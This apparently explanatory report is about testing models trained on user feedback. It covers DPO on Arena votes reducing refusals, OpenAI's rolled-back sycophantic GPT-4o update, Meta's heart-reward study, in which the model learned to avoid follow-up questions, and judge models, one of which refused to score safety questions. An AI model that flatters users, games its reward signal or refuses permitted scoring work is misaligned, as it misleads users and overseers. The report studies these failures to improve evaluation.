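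Training on users' preferences can instead make a model refuse too little. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two models with DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, and their refusals of harmful requests fell by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points. A developer who tested only for over-refusal could mistake this for progress, so the test also needs harmful prompts that the model should still refuse.

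### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 had, in effect, trained the model to avoid disagreeing with users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' votes, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

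OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had also added these votes to training. A model trained to get thumbs-up votes should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. A more direct test would give both versions of the model prompts in which the user is mistaken or proposes something harmful, and count how often each version objects.

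Class imbalance may have had nothing to do with the failure. OpenAI's account doesn't give the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down votes or how the company weighted them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. Training otherwise identical models with the vote reward at zero, half and full strength would have helped separate its effect from other causes. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch.

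### Meta's Love Reactions

Meta's study of heart reactions comes closer to the procedure above, because Han and colleagues compared three strengths of the same signal. They trained versions of Llama 3 70B with a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7, a safety reward weighted 0.3, and a heart reward weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The heart reward came from the model trained on heart reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

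| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in response length | | +1% | −2% |
| Closing follow-up questions | | About half as many | About half as many |

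Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming of the reward at a weight of 0.1 and considered that version a healthy balance. But it asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, a drop as large as the one at a weight of 0.3. Since hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation, the model learned to avoid questions that would continue it. Measuring response length or refusal rate would not have revealed this.

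The gains also varied by use. Among the most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a developer of a general assistant would want separate results for factual questions.

The experiment varied the weight of the heart reward as a whole but kept hearts at 10% of the reward model's training data, so it can't show what a different class ratio would have done. The ratio probably mattered little, because training picked the best of four responses to each prompt, and changing the ratio should leave their order almost unchanged. Counting missing hearts as negatives is a more likely cause, since a helpful question in the middle of a conversation rarely gets a heart.

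### Who should judge the answers

Comparing several models across many topics can take thousands of ratings, so most developers will want a language model to do some of the judging, but it may overlook the faults that users complain about. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected answers that had drawn complaints in real conversations. They had models revise each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it, and looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision in 34% of cases when a large model had written both revisions, and in 54% when a small model had written them.

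A language model also judged which revisions had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on the real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24). The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers planted in answers to hard technical questions, where the kappa was 0.81. There, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favored changes of style over corrections of content. It also did worse on errors that a similarly capable model couldn't fix without help.

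In a test of avoidance, the judge should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether a response refuses, adds an unnecessary warning or fixes a stated complaint. People should judge overall quality for at least part of the sample. The developer also has to count the cases in which the judge declines to answer. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, a Claude model, had refused to score two of six safety questions, whichever model had answered them. The averages in their earlier reports had excluded those questions with no note of the omission.

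If people can check only some of the judge's verdicts, PU learning can estimate which of the others they would reject. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PUAudit, which treats preferences confirmed by people as positives and the judge's remaining verdicts as unlabeled. A separate model represents each comparison as a list of numbers that describes how the preferred answer differs from the other. PUAudit then matches unchecked verdicts to the confirmed ones, up to the number expected to be correct, and reverses those that match poorly.

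On human preference data, this raised a Mistral judge's agreement with people from 38–59%, depending on the type of question, to 63–68%. Reversing every verdict would have achieved almost all of the largest gain, 26 points, because the judge originally agreed with people only 37.6% of the time on that type of question. Reversal would have given 62.4% agreement, compared with PUAudit's 63.5%. For a stronger Qwen judge, agreement rose on four types of question and fell slightly on two. For a third judge, it fell by 12 points on one type, though with only 172 comparisons.

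Zhang and colleagues assume that better answers differ from worse ones in one consistent direction, which is risky when searching for unusual failures. If most of the confirmed verdicts favor fuller answers, a correct verdict in favor of a short clarifying question may match none of them, and PUAudit would reverse it. In their experiments, they also chose the confirmed verdicts at random, whereas reviewers in practice often choose what to check. A developer could use PUAudit to decide which verdicts people should check first, and have them also check a random sample of the rest to catch errors it misses.
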